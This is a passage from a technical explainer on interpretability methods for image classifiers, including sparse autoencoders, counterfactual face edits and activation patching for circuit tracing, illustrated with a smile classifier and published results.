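The encoder turns x into z, a list that is usually much longer than x, with perhaps 2,048 numbers. Each number in z is the value of one feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's own pattern of 256 numbers and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower the loss

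|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero, so that each x becomes a sum of only a few patterns. The designers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity.

The penalty also shrinks the features that remain. If x contains a single pattern of length 1 with strength s, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at z = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 1, the SAE would record a broad smile of strength 5 as 4.5 and a faint smile of strength 0.4 as 0. Another version replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the K largest features.

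In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on an object classifier that, like the example network, is made of filters. She sampled activations at ten positions in each training image and trained on five billion activations in total.

Training gives the features numbers, not names. Researchers usually name a feature from the image patches where it is most active, as they do with filters. To test the name, they can change the feature's value and run the rest of the network. Stevens and colleagues first record the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. They then change z to a new list z*, decode it and add the error back, which gives

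x + D(z* − z)

If a "visible teeth" feature has a value of 2, setting it to zero subtracts twice its pattern from the activations and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the error term, nobody could tell whether a change in d came from removing the feature or from an inaccurate reconstruction.

### Blue feathers and landing gear

Some studies of vision networks do not include this test. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images. In layer 36, they found 90 features that were each active for every object label in a natural group, such as whales or warships, and for no other labels. They did not change any of the features, so their results do not show whether the features affect any output.

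Stevens and colleagues did change features. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected the wing, found a feature whose top images showed blue feathers, and reduced that feature's value. The predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" feature throughout a picture. The labels of the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", but the labels of other patches hardly changed.

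In both cases, changing the feature changed the output as its name would suggest, which is direct evidence of causal influence. But the researchers found these individual examples by manual exploration. The examples show that a single feature can determine an answer, but not how often that happens.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports less encouraging averages. Sharma's classifier sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last grid of activations has 7 by 7 positions, with 768 numbers at each. An SAE with 8,192 features reconstructed those activations, capturing 99.78% of their variance. Sharma selected eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear and cabin windows, and took the 50 image patches where each was most active. Sharma then either blurred those patches or set the feature to zero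 inside the network.

| Change | Fall in the correct family's score | Fall with a random region or feature | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |
| Set the feature to zero at that position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring the larger region had about 46 times the effect of removing the feature everywhere. The features were therefore located in parts of the picture that mattered, but none of the eight was decisive by itself. Some of the gap is expected, because blurring up to nine of the 49 positions also removes evidence unrelated to the chosen feature.

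The comparison with random features is not very informative, because most features in a sparse list are zero at any given position, and removing one of those changes nothing, just as with dead filters. Sharma also does not report how many features are active at once. If hundreds are, several could share the evidence for landing gear, and removing one would change little, as with redundant filters. Sharma suggests removing groups of related features in future work.

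### A smile in a face-recognition template

Research on SAEs for faces has concentrated on recognising people. A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that programs compare to decide whether two photographs show the same person. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the 512-number templates of four such networks. Each SAE had 8,192 features, with about 32 active at a time.

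SCOUT uses CLIP to find a feature that fits a phrase such as "bald person". It picks the 1,024 faces that match the phrase best and the 1,024 that match it worst, then ranks the features by how much more often they are active in the matching group. To check a candidate, it takes the 10,000 faces that activate the feature most, after removing repeats of the same person. It keeps the feature only if CLIP classifies at least 80% of them as matching the phrase.

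The researchers then added a multiple of the feature's pattern to a template and used a separate network to turn the result into a picture. For "smiling", at least a tenth of the edits raised CLIP's confidence in a smile by 0.84. The edited templates had an average similarity of 0.86 to the originals, where 1 means no change. StyleCLIP, a method that edits the picture and then computes a new template, raised the confidence by up to 0.92, but similarity fell to 0.63.

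The templates therefore contain enough information about smiling for another network to draw a smile, even though the face-recognition network's own answers barely depend on the smiling feature. That network has no output for expressions, and even a strong push along any one feature increased the share of missed matches between photographs of the same person by at most half a percentage point.

Todorov and colleagues also used CLIP to help choose the features and then to judge the edited pictures. They used different phrases for the two steps, which guards against a result that depends on the wording. But if CLIP itself associated visible teeth with smiling, the "smiling" feature might be mostly about teeth, and neither step would reveal it, even with different phrases.

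### What a study of expressions would have to measure

A search of preprints found no sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a face-expression classifier, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest work on emotions, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026), applies SAEs to language models.

A study of the example network could start with the 300 hidden units, where the arithmetic is exact. Since d is a weighted sum of those units, it is also a sum of contributions from the SAE's features, plus a constant and whatever the reconstruction error contributes. An invented photograph with a d of 3 might give:

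| Part of the sum | Contribution to d |
|---|---|
| Feature named "raised lip corners" | 1.6 |
| Feature named "visible teeth" | 0.9 |
| Feature named "bright left cheek" | 0.3 |
| Constant | −0.2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.4 |

The designers would have to report the error's contribution for many photographs, including sad ones. In this example, d would still be 2.6 without the error. If the error's contribution were often larger than d, the named features would not explain the label.

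The designers would also have to test each filter's name on new photographs. For example, photographs of closed-lip smiles and bared teeth would show whether a filter responds to lip corners or to teeth.

In earlier layers, the contributions do not simply add up, so the designers would have to change features and run the network again. They would need to measure the average change in d and the share of labels that change, separately for happy and sad faces. They should compare each result with the effect of removing other equally active features, and remove related features both one at a time and together. As with filters, they would also need an untrained copy of the classifier as a control.

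### Whether the features belong to the network

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still lose part of what the network does with them. Sharma's 99.78% is a share of the variance in the activations, and d could depend on a pattern that varies very little. In face recognition, it can be hard to get both an accurate reconstruction and a readable explanation. SCOUT's reconstructed templates have an average similarity to the originals of only 0.77 to 0.83. FaceMINT, an earlier toolkit, reached more than 0.999, but it used 65,536 features, with 200 or 400 active at a time. An explanation that lists 400 features for one face would be nearly as hard to read as the template. Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back, which preserves the network's answer but leaves the error unexplained.

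A second SAE trained on the same network may also find different features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025) for the claim that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. It also cites Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features can differ between separately trained SAEs, while the broader space they occupy is reproducible.

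An SAE can learn unhelpful features, as an example with smiles shows. Suppose visible teeth add (1, 0) to two activations and raised lip corners add (0, 1). In the training photographs, 80% of the smiles are broad grins at (1, 1) and 20% are closed-lip smiles at (0, 1). A dictionary with one pattern for teeth and one for lip corners can reconstruct all of them perfectly, with an average sparsity penalty of 1.8λ. A dictionary with one pattern for the whole grin, (0.71, 0.71), and one for closed-lip smiles, (0, 1), can also reconstruct them perfectly, but its average penalty is only 1.33λ. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though it merges teeth and lip corners into one pattern.

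That SAE would be of little use to designers who want to know which of the two cues the network relies on. Its feature for closed-lip smiles would be zero for grins, although the lip corners are raised in both. The SAE might also reconstruct an angry face with bared teeth, (1, 0), as a grin. With more angry faces in the training data, or room for more features, it might separate the cues, so the list of features depends on these choices as well as on the network.

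Researchers can also introduce errors when they name features. Stevens and colleagues found a DINOv2 feature that was active on pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. One of Sharma's features mainly responds to rear landing gear, but all 50 of its top patches come from Boeing 737s, so the label "Boeing 737" would also fit those patches.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of language processing and found that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to conclude how well SAEs work.

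Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs by arguing that the negative results mostly concern concepts that researchers had already chosen. Across 113 text-classification tasks, for example, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. Peng and colleagues attribute this to information lost in the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. They think SAEs are much better suited to finding concepts that nobody had thought to test. Researchers can then check those concepts without the SAE, so an unreliable feature does less harm.

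This is a sensible division of labour, though most of the evidence for it comes from work on text. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared methods on a vision network and found that SAE directions were easier to interpret than single units. But K-means, an older and simpler method that sorts activations into clusters, did better still. Designers looking for unexpected cues should probably try both.

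If the top images for a feature all showed lipstick, the designers of the example network could photograph the same people smiling with and without lipstick and compare d. This would give them evidence about lipstick's effect that does not depend on the SAE. But if the SAE had merged lipstick and grins into one feature, they might never think to take those photographs.

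## Changing the face and watching the answer change

Designers can photograph someone with and without lipstick, but almost nobody can raise their lip corners exactly halfway while keeping the rest of the face still. Designers can instead use software that draws faces to change one movement at a time, by any amount.

### One movement at a time

In *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, Inagaki and colleagues (2022) used drawn faces to examine networks trained on photographs from Sweden (the KDEF collection) and Japan (the KRC collection). They used photographs of 60 people from each collection, all posing six emotions and a neutral face. They converted the photographs to greyscale, gave every face the same average brightness and contrast, and masked everything outside an oval around the face.

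They trained 40 networks on each collection. In each network, they kept the filters of the object classifier AlexNet and trained only three new layers on top of them. The last layer had seven output units, one for each label. For each run, they randomly chose 40 people whose photographs were used for training and 12 whose photographs were used for the final test.

The researchers then drew a neutral face and raised each of 20 action units (AUs) from zero to full strength in 11 steps, keeping the others at zero. At each step they recorded the seven scores before softmax and subtracted the neutral face's scores, which gave a curve for each combination of label and AU.

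The happy score rose steadily with AU12 (raised lip corners) in both groups of networks. When the researchers added the two groups' curves together, the sad score fell as AU12 increased. In a network with only the labels happy and sad, both effects would raise d. AU27, which stretches the mouth open, lowered the happy score slightly in the Swedish-trained networks and more and more strongly in the Japanese-trained ones.

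Across all 20 movements, the happy curves of the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The correlation was only 0.18 for sad and 0.12 for angry, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. AU22, which pushes the lips forward into a funnel, lowered the sad score in the Swedish-trained networks and raised it in the Japanese-trained ones. Both groups used the same training code, so the photographs determined whether AU22 raised or lowered the score.

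### Similar curves, wrong answers

The Swedish-trained networks were right 76% of the time on new people from their own collection, and the Japanese-trained networks were right 75% of the time on new people from theirs. Guessing would give 14%. When the researchers tested each group on the other collection's photographs, accuracy fell to 41% for the Swedish-trained networks and 50% for the Japanese-trained ones.

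The curves explain some of these errors. Networks confused two labels more often when one label's curve in one group resembled the other label's curve in the other group. Over the 49 pairs of labels, the rank correlation between resemblance and confusion was 0.59 in one direction of the swap and 0.49 in the other.

But the curves don't explain the results for happy faces. The happy curves were the most alike of all seven, yet the Swedish-trained networks did no better than guessing on happy Japanese faces. A designer who knew only that the happy score rises with AU12 would have predicted that they would do better. The answer depends on which of seven scores is highest, so another score may have risen further than the happy score. The photographs may also differ in ways that action units do not describe, such as lighting or the shape of the face.

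Inagaki and colleagues attribute the differences to culture, noting that human observers rated the expressions in the two collections about equally intense. But with only one collection per country, the study can't separate the effect of culture from that of the camera, the lighting or the instructions given to the people posing. All the drawn faces also had the average skin texture of the Swedish collection, which may have been less similar to the images used to train the Japanese-trained networks.

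The curves show whether a single movement raises or lowers a score from a neutral face, but they cannot show the effect of combining movements. If a happy score rose only when the cheeks and the lip corners went up together, the curves for both movements would be flat. The researchers acknowledge this and call their curves a first approximation. Twenty movements form 190 pairs and 1,048,576 on-or-off combinations, although some are impossible, such as lips pressed together in a wide-open mouth. The example network could label a million drawn faces within hours, but the results might not hold for real photographs.

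Designers can vary other properties in the same way. In *Analysis of convolutional neural networks reveals the computational properties*, Lim, Inagaki and colleagues (2023) varied how fine the detail was in pictures shown to networks with only two layers of filters. These networks were built to imitate a fast visual pathway in the brain. Some units near the output responded most strongly to detail of a certain size in the picture, and others to detail of a certain size relative to the face. A unit of the first kind could respond differently to the same smile if the person stood further from the camera.

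### The nearest face with the other label

Designers can also leave the choice of change to a program. A counterfactual image is a realistic altered version of a photograph that makes the classifier change its answer. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search for one as an optimisation problem. For a photograph x that the example network labels happy, it becomes

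find the x′ with the smallest distance from x, such that d(x′) < 0 and x′ is in M

Here M is the set of realistic images. The distance term keeps the rest of the photograph as it was, so the difference between x and x′ is small enough to understand. The condition on d guarantees that the label changes.

Without M, the problem is easy to solve but the result is useless. The program could compute the slope of d for each pixel and change that pixel's brightness slightly in the direction that lowers d. Suppose d is 3 and the slopes have an average size of 0.02. Changing all 9,216 pixels by an amount h lowers d by about 9,216 × 0.02 × h, or 184h, if the slopes stay constant. An h of just over 0.016 would then change the label. The network's brightness values have a standard deviation of 1, so if the original photograph had a standard deviation of 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each pixel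 changes by less than one grey level.

A change to a photograph that nobody can see, but that switches the network's answer from happy to sad, is called an adversarial change. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, warn that ordinary gradient methods tend to produce one when used to find a counterfactual. The altered image is faithful evidence about the network, which does answer sad. But the change has no property that a person could name, so it doesn't tell the designers whether the lips or the teeth mattered. Requiring the altered image to look realistic doesn't solve this, because it already does. The change itself has to be realistic, meaning that it should be one of the ways in which photographs of faces differ from each other.

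### How a generator keeps the edit realistic

Goldwasser and Hooker make the changes inside an image generator. Their generator, StyleGAN3, turns a short list of numbers z into a picture G(z) of a face. The program first finds the z that best reproduces the photograph, then adjusts z instead of the pixels:

z ← z − η · ∂d(G(z)) / ∂z

Here η is the step size. A small change in z alters thousands of pixels together, for example by closing the mouth, so the result still looks like a face. The classifier in the paper's smile experiment had the same layout as the example network, with three layers of filters and two dense layers, and labeled 91% of test photographs correctly. For a smiling face, the target smile probability was 0.25. Of six examples in the paper, three show an obvious change and three show a subtle one.

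The method fails if the generator cannot reproduce the photograph. In some of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, the reconstruction altered the person's profile, eyes or hair before the search began.

Most recent methods use diffusion models. To train one, a program mixes photographs with random noise ε:

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The photograph is almost clean when α is close to 1 and almost pure noise when α is close to 0. The model learns to predict ε from xₜ, so subtracting its prediction gives a cleaner picture. To edit a face, the program adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, then removes it in steps, each time nudging the picture towards a lower d.

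The noise covers patterns too faint to see. With α at 0.9, it has a standard deviation of 0.32, about twenty times the adversarial change of 0.016. When the model removes the noise, it fills in what photographs of faces usually contain, which rarely includes such patterns. A closed mouth survives because it is a much larger change. The protection is incomplete, because the nudges can add new patterns, and Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output can also jump erratically between realistic images.

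### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender and colleagues designed their algorithm, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), to deal with such jumps. In simplified form:

```
copy = smoothed copy of the classifier
found = empty list
repeat for each counterfactual wanted:
    z = x
    repeat until the ORIGINAL classifier's d for z is low enough:
        add noise to z, remove it with the diffusion model,
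            and compute the copy's d for the result
        slope = change in that d per unit change in z
        z = z - step size * slope
        undo changes that repeat a counterfactual in found
        undo changes in regions that hardly differ from x
    add z to found
sort the counterfactuals into groups and rank them
```

The copy is a second network trained to give the same answers as the first. Its training includes adversarial images, blends of two photographs and softened labels, and its units use a smoothed version of the step that turns negative sums into zero. All of this makes d change more gradually.

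Suppose that d falls from 3 to −2 as a smile disappears, but also drops briefly below zero when the lip corners have moved by only 2%. A search on the original network might stop in that narrow dip and return a face that is still plainly smiling. The smoothed copy has no dip, so a search using it continues until the smile has mostly gone. However, the result shows the general trend and leaves out the dip, which is part of what the original network computes. The change of label is still real, because the original network's output determines when the search stops.

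To keep the edit sparse, the program resets regions that hardly differ from the photograph to their original pixels and uses the diffusion model to blend the borders. ACE, an earlier method, does this once at the end, while SCE does it at every step.

The line about earlier counterfactuals makes the results differ. If the first one removed a smile by closing the mouth, the second has to remove it another way. The program usually finds only one or two counterfactuals for each photograph.

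### Results for smiles

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE and two other diffusion methods, DiME and FastDiME. At each step, DiME removes all the remaining noise to get a clean picture for the classifier, while FastDiME estimates the clean picture in a single calculation. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained to label CelebA photographs as smiling or not.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a copyright-style mark to the bottom right corner of the photographs so that the mark correlated with smiling, then trained a classifier on them. The mark is an easy shortcut to learn because it always looks much the same and appears in the same place.

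The columns of the table measure different things, all in percent:

- **Flips** is the share of photographs for which the method changed the classifier's answer.
- **Confirmed** is the share of those flips that also occur in another copy of the classifier, trained from a new random start. A change that exploits accidents of particular weights should fail this test.
- **Sparsity** compares the edit's effect on different properties, such as CelebA's 40 attributes as scored by a separate network. It is 100 if only one property changes and 0 if all change equally.
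- **Diversity** is 0 if two counterfactuals for the same photograph change the same properties in the same proportions, and higher if they differ.
- **Confirmed, of all** is the product of the first two columns.

| Method | Flips | Confirmed | Sparsity | Diversity | Confirmed, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plain photographs* | | | | | |
| ACE | 99.0 | 98.0 | 78.9 | 19.2 | 97.0 |
| DiME | 100.0 | 91.0 | 73.0 | 42.4 | 91.0 |
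| FastDiME | 100.0 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 38.8 | 78.0 |
| SCE | 81.0 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 75.0 |
| *With copyright mark* | | | | | |
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 19.0 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 94.0 |

On plain photographs, ACE beat SCE on every measure except diversity. SCE failed to flip the network's answer on almost a fifth of them, and it had the lowest share of confirmed flips overall.

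The mark reversed the order. DiME still changed the answer for 88.5% of the photographs, but only about one in eight of those changes also worked on the second copy, so most were probably adversarial. A designer looking at DiME's pictures could not have told which ones to trust. SCE produced a confirmed flip for 94% of the photographs.

The study also reports a dominant rate for the marked photographs. This rate measures how often the edit changes the stronger of two competing cues, relative to how often that cue is the stronger one. FastDiME scored highest at 86.6%, followed by SCE at 81.7%, DiME at 74.7% and ACE at 70.0%. These figures cover only the photographs that each method flipped.

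SCE's advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. SCE searches on a copy of the classifier, and the test for confirmed flips uses another copy made from the same original, which probably favours SCE. When a vision transformer, a different type of network, replaced ResNet-18, SCE flipped 66.5% of the marked photographs, and only 63.9% of those flips passed the test. SCE therefore had confirmed flips for about 42% of the marked photographs, compared with 32% for ACE.

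The researchers removed parts of SCE one at a time to see which were necessary, using synthetic pictures of a square against a background rather than faces. Without smoothing, SCE flipped 2% of the answers instead of all of them. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5%, and fewer than half of those flips passed the test with a second copy.

The pictures themselves are more informative than the scores. For one smiling face without a copyright mark, SCE found two ways to change the answer. One covered the smile with heavy make-up. The other drew a dark outline around the face and left the smile alone. A person would still say that the second face is smiling, so at least part of the classifier's answer depends on something else. (Bender and colleagues also used counterfactuals to repair classifiers that rely on shortcuts.)

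### Confining the edit

Some methods limit which part of the picture may change. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can help. An earlier method had altered a photograph of a jay until a classifier called it a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had mattered. The paper's method, RCSB, uses a region set before the search and changes only the pixels inside it. The region can come from an attribution map, an object detector or a user with a digital brush.

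Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, let the region move during the search. At every step, the program computes the slope of the classification loss for each pixel and allows changes only where the slopes are steepest. For smiles, it uses the top 5% of pixels, about 820 in a CelebA picture of 128 by 128, and widens the area slightly. Guo and colleagues compared their results with published figures for the same task:

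| Method | Flips | FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 0.73 | 3.72 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 0.76 | 3.12 |
| ACE | 97.6% | 1.27 | 0.87 | 2.94 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.98 | 0.91 | 2.24 |
| MaskDiME | 100.0% | 0.71 | 0.91 | 2.78 |

FID compares the edited pictures as a group with real photographs, and a lower score is better. Face similarity uses a face-recognition network to compare each edited face with its original, and is 1 if nothing has changed. The last column is the average number of CelebA's 40 attributes that an edit switched on or off.

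MaskDiME flipped every answer and had the best FID. That score is partly due to leaving most of each picture untouched, which keeps it similar to real photographs. A fairer version of FID splits the photographs into two halves and compares the edited pictures from one half with the originals in the other. MaskDiME's lead over ACE then shrinks to 3.29 against 3.97. None of these measures tests whether the same edits also flip the answers of a second copy of the classifier.

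The mask also limits what the method can find. Editing 5% of the pixels cannot show that a classifier responds to the lighting of the whole face, as it might. And because the mask depends on the plain gradient, it can leave out a cue that lies on a plateau. Repeated runs reveal little more because their results are so similar. Guo and colleagues measured a difference of 0.04 across five runs on the same photograph, compared with 0.21 for DiME. They argue that much of DiME's variety comes from irrelevant changes to the background.

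### More smile than the network needed

A realistic edit can include changes that the classifier did not respond to. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* that these extra details lead viewers to believe that the classifier relies on them.

Suppose a network ignores the lip corners and computes d = 4t − 1, where t is the visible share of the teeth. A sad face with closed lips has a d of −1, and the answer becomes happy once more than a quarter of the teeth show. The smallest edit would uncover those teeth and leave the lip corners down. But the generator learned from photographs of celebrities, in which people with visible teeth are usually smiling. Raising the lip corners as well therefore makes the face count as more realistic, but it also increases the distance term. If the gain in realism outweighs the added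 distance, the program returns an ordinary smile, and the designers wrongly conclude that the network recognises smiles.

The last column of the table suggests that this is a real risk. Turning a smile on or off should change one attribute, "Smiling", but every method changed more than two on average. Some of the extra changes may be unavoidable, since a grin also opens the mouth. The count can't show which of the changed attributes the classifier used.

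Goldwasser and Hooker developed scores that list what changed between a photograph and its counterfactual, but they left these scores out for the smile classifier because smiling seemed straightforward. They also removed "mouth slightly open" from their list of attributes, although it is the attribute closest to visible teeth.

Sobieski and colleagues claim that confining the changes to a fixed region makes it certain what the new answer is based on. The designers then know which region changed the answer, but not which property of that region, since the mouth contains several possible cues. To separate these cues, the designers can undo parts of the counterfactual. If they restore the original lip corners but keep the new teeth, and the answer is still happy, the raised corners were not needed for this face.

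Some of the surplus can come from other networks used in the search. Luu and colleagues object to methods that use gradients from a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, because the picture may then reflect what that classifier has learned. SCE's smoothed copy raises a similar but milder concern, since its only task is to imitate the classifier under study.

### One change that is enough

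A counterfactual shows one change that is enough to alter one answer, but other changes may also be enough. Sobieski and colleagues found that a classifier would relabel a cat as a tiger if either the cat's paws or its snout had a tiger's colouring. Someone who saw only the version with the striped paws might think the classifier identifies tigers by their paws.

With enough counterfactuals, designers can learn something about the rule. Integrated gradients could not show whether a network needs both raised lip corners and visible teeth or whether either suffices, but the smallest edits differ:

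| | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| From a broad grin to "sad" | Lower the corners or cover the teeth | Do both |
| From a closed-lip frown to "happy" | Raise the corners and show the teeth | Do one of the two |

To tell the rules apart, the program has to find the smallest edit that changes the answer from happy to sad, and the smallest that changes it from sad to happy. The generator also has to be able to change one cue without the other. If it always changes both, it will turn the grin into a closed-lip frown and the frown into a grin, whichever rule the network follows.

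The starting value of d also matters. If a photograph has a d of 0.1, almost any edit that lowers d will change the label, and the program may return a faint mixture of unrelated changes. In such cases, Bender and colleagues prefer a clear change to one feature, even if it is larger than necessary. Designers should therefore record how far d moves as well as whether the label changes. If closing the lips lowers d by 0.2, the label changes for a face that starts at 0.1 but not for one that starts at 3.

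## Tracing the computation from pixels to label

If closing a person's lips lowers d by 0.2, the designers know that the network responds to something in the mouth, but not how the changed pixels lower d. To explain that, they would have to name the intermediate quantities the network computes, identify the connections that combine them, and show that this part of the network, which researchers call a circuit, reproduces the answer.

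To find a circuit, researchers need to know how features interact as well as what each one represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that features describe activations in isolation, while much of a network's behaviour depends on how they interact across layers. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares an unexplained network to a program with lines such as "is_curve = ???" and "is_dog = ???". To fill in the blanks, researchers have to work out what the units respond to and then what the weights between them do. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the work as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, test the guess, and revise it if it fails.

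### A hypothesis for the example network

For a smile, the example network's missing definitions might read:

```
layer 1   level     = a light strip above a dark one
          rising    = the same, sloping up to the right
          falling   = the same, sloping down to the right
layer 2   curve_L   = falling on the left, level on the right
          curve_R   = level on the left, rising on the right
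layer 3   corner_L  = curve_L with smooth cheek beside it
          corner_R  = curve_R with smooth cheek beside it
hidden    smile     = max(0, corner_L in the lower left quarter
                           + corner_R in the lower right quarter - 1)
output    d         = 5 * smile - 2
```

Activations in the three filter layers depend on patches 5, 14 and 32 pixels wide, which are about the right sizes to contain a short edge, a lip corner, and a lip corner with some cheek, respectively. If both corners have an activation of 1, smile is 1 and d is 3. If both activations are 0, d is −2.

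All of this is a hypothesis. Training might instead produce a detector for teeth, or spread the computation over hundreds of filters with no simple description. But the designers can test the hypothesis. If it is correct, the weights on the right side of the 5 by 5 square connecting "rising" to "curve_R" should be positive, and those on the left should be close to zero. Hiding half of the mouth should also lower d from 3 to −2, because the smile unit needs both corners.

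### Activation patching

Activation patching tests how much a part of the network contributes to the difference between two answers. The program runs a happy face through the network, gets a d of 3, and saves all the activations. It then runs a sad face and gets a d of −2. Finally, it runs the sad face again, but replaces one third-layer filter's 576 activations with those saved from the happy face and lets the later layers recompute. If d is now 1, the filter has restored

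(1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5

of the difference. Ablation would have set the filter to zero, a value it might never take on a real face. Patching uses values that the network produced for a real photograph.

If the two photographs show different people, the filter's activations may differ because of a beard or the lighting as well as the expression, and the program copies those differences too. Two photographs of the same person in the same position would be better. The second photograph could also be a counterfactual image, if the edit changed little besides the expression.

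The shares of different filters need not add up to 1. Suppose that filters A and B together account for the whole difference, so copying both from the happy run gives a d of 3. What each restores by itself depends on how the later layers combine them:

| How A and B combine | A copied into the sad run | B copied into the sad run | Sum | Loss when sad A goes into the happy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
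| They add up | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 3/5 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The smile unit in the sketch needs both corners, so copying only one lip-corner filter into the sad run would change nothing. A designer who patched only in that direction would conclude that neither filter mattered. The last column shows why it helps to patch in both directions. A share can also be negative if the filter lowers d, or greater than 1 if another filter was lowering d.

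### Curves in InceptionV1

Researchers first traced circuits in image networks by hand, most thoroughly in the object classifier InceptionV1. The 2020 article *Zoom In* describes a circle detector built from curves, a dog-head detector built from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector built from wheels and windows.

The explanation of the curve detectors is the most complete. *Curve Detectors* argues that these units respond to curves of many sizes, regardless of colour, brightness or texture, and have no meaningful second function. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds them out of lines and edges. To test their explanation, they built a small network by hand from its main ideas. The handmade units responded approximately as the trained ones did over a range of curve sizes and angles.

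This is a demanding test, because a badly mistaken description would probably not produce a working curve detector. But it covers only one family of units, in early layers far from the output label. Sparse autoencoders have since uncovered additional curve detectors in InceptionV1 that were missed when single units were studied, so the account of even this well-studied family was incomplete.

Tracing by hand is also slow, and *EXP-CAM* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers, gives this as the reason early circuit studies did not scale. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the steps that several earlier studies of language models had followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, collect inputs that produce it, choose a measure of success, and decide how finely to divide the network. A program can then use patching to find the connections that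 the behaviour depends on.

### Connections in vision transformers

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapts this procedure to vision transformers, which have a different design from the example network. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. Attention heads move information between patches, and small dense networks called MLPs process each patch separately. Every head and MLP adds its result to a running total. An edge is the contribution that one head or MLP makes to the input of a later one.

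To find the circuit for zebras, the researchers took 128 photographs that the model labelled correctly. They paired each with a copy in which software had removed the zebra and filled the gap with plausible background. The input to any part v is then

input to v = sum over earlier parts u of: rᵤ(x) if the edge from u to v is in the circuit, rᵤ(x̃) if it is not

Here rᵤ is the contribution of part u, x is the original photograph and x̃ is the copy without the zebra. The program starts with every edge in the circuit and tries removing them one by one. If removing an edge makes a small enough change in the zebra score, the program leaves it out. The researchers call the final circuit faithful if the model, restricted to that circuit, classifies nearly as accurately as before.

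They tested ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP. The paper lists settings for 20 classes, including church, parachute, zebra and nine kinds of dog. In ViT-B, the circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy on their classes with fewer than 10% of the edges. A model of this size has about 2,000 edges of the kinds in the paper, so such a circuit has about 200 or fewer. A faster method that estimates each edge's effect from slopes needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

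The circuits also affected the model's answers in predictable ways. OpenCLIP can mislabel an object as the word written across the picture. The researchers found the circuits behind this error and suppressed the effect of the writing along the circuits' edges. With large lettering, the share of pictures that the model labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while its accuracy on pictures without writing fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same to an equal number of random edges was much less effective.

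When the network is "restricted to the circuit", the other 90% of it still processes the picture without the zebra, including the grass. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design so that the circuits would describe objects and leave out background cues. This would be a drawback for a face classifier that relies on a shortcut. If the happy and sad versions of a photograph had the same bright lighting, every edge that carried information about the lighting could drop out of the circuit. The lighting would still raise d, so the circuit would look faithful even though it left the lighting out.

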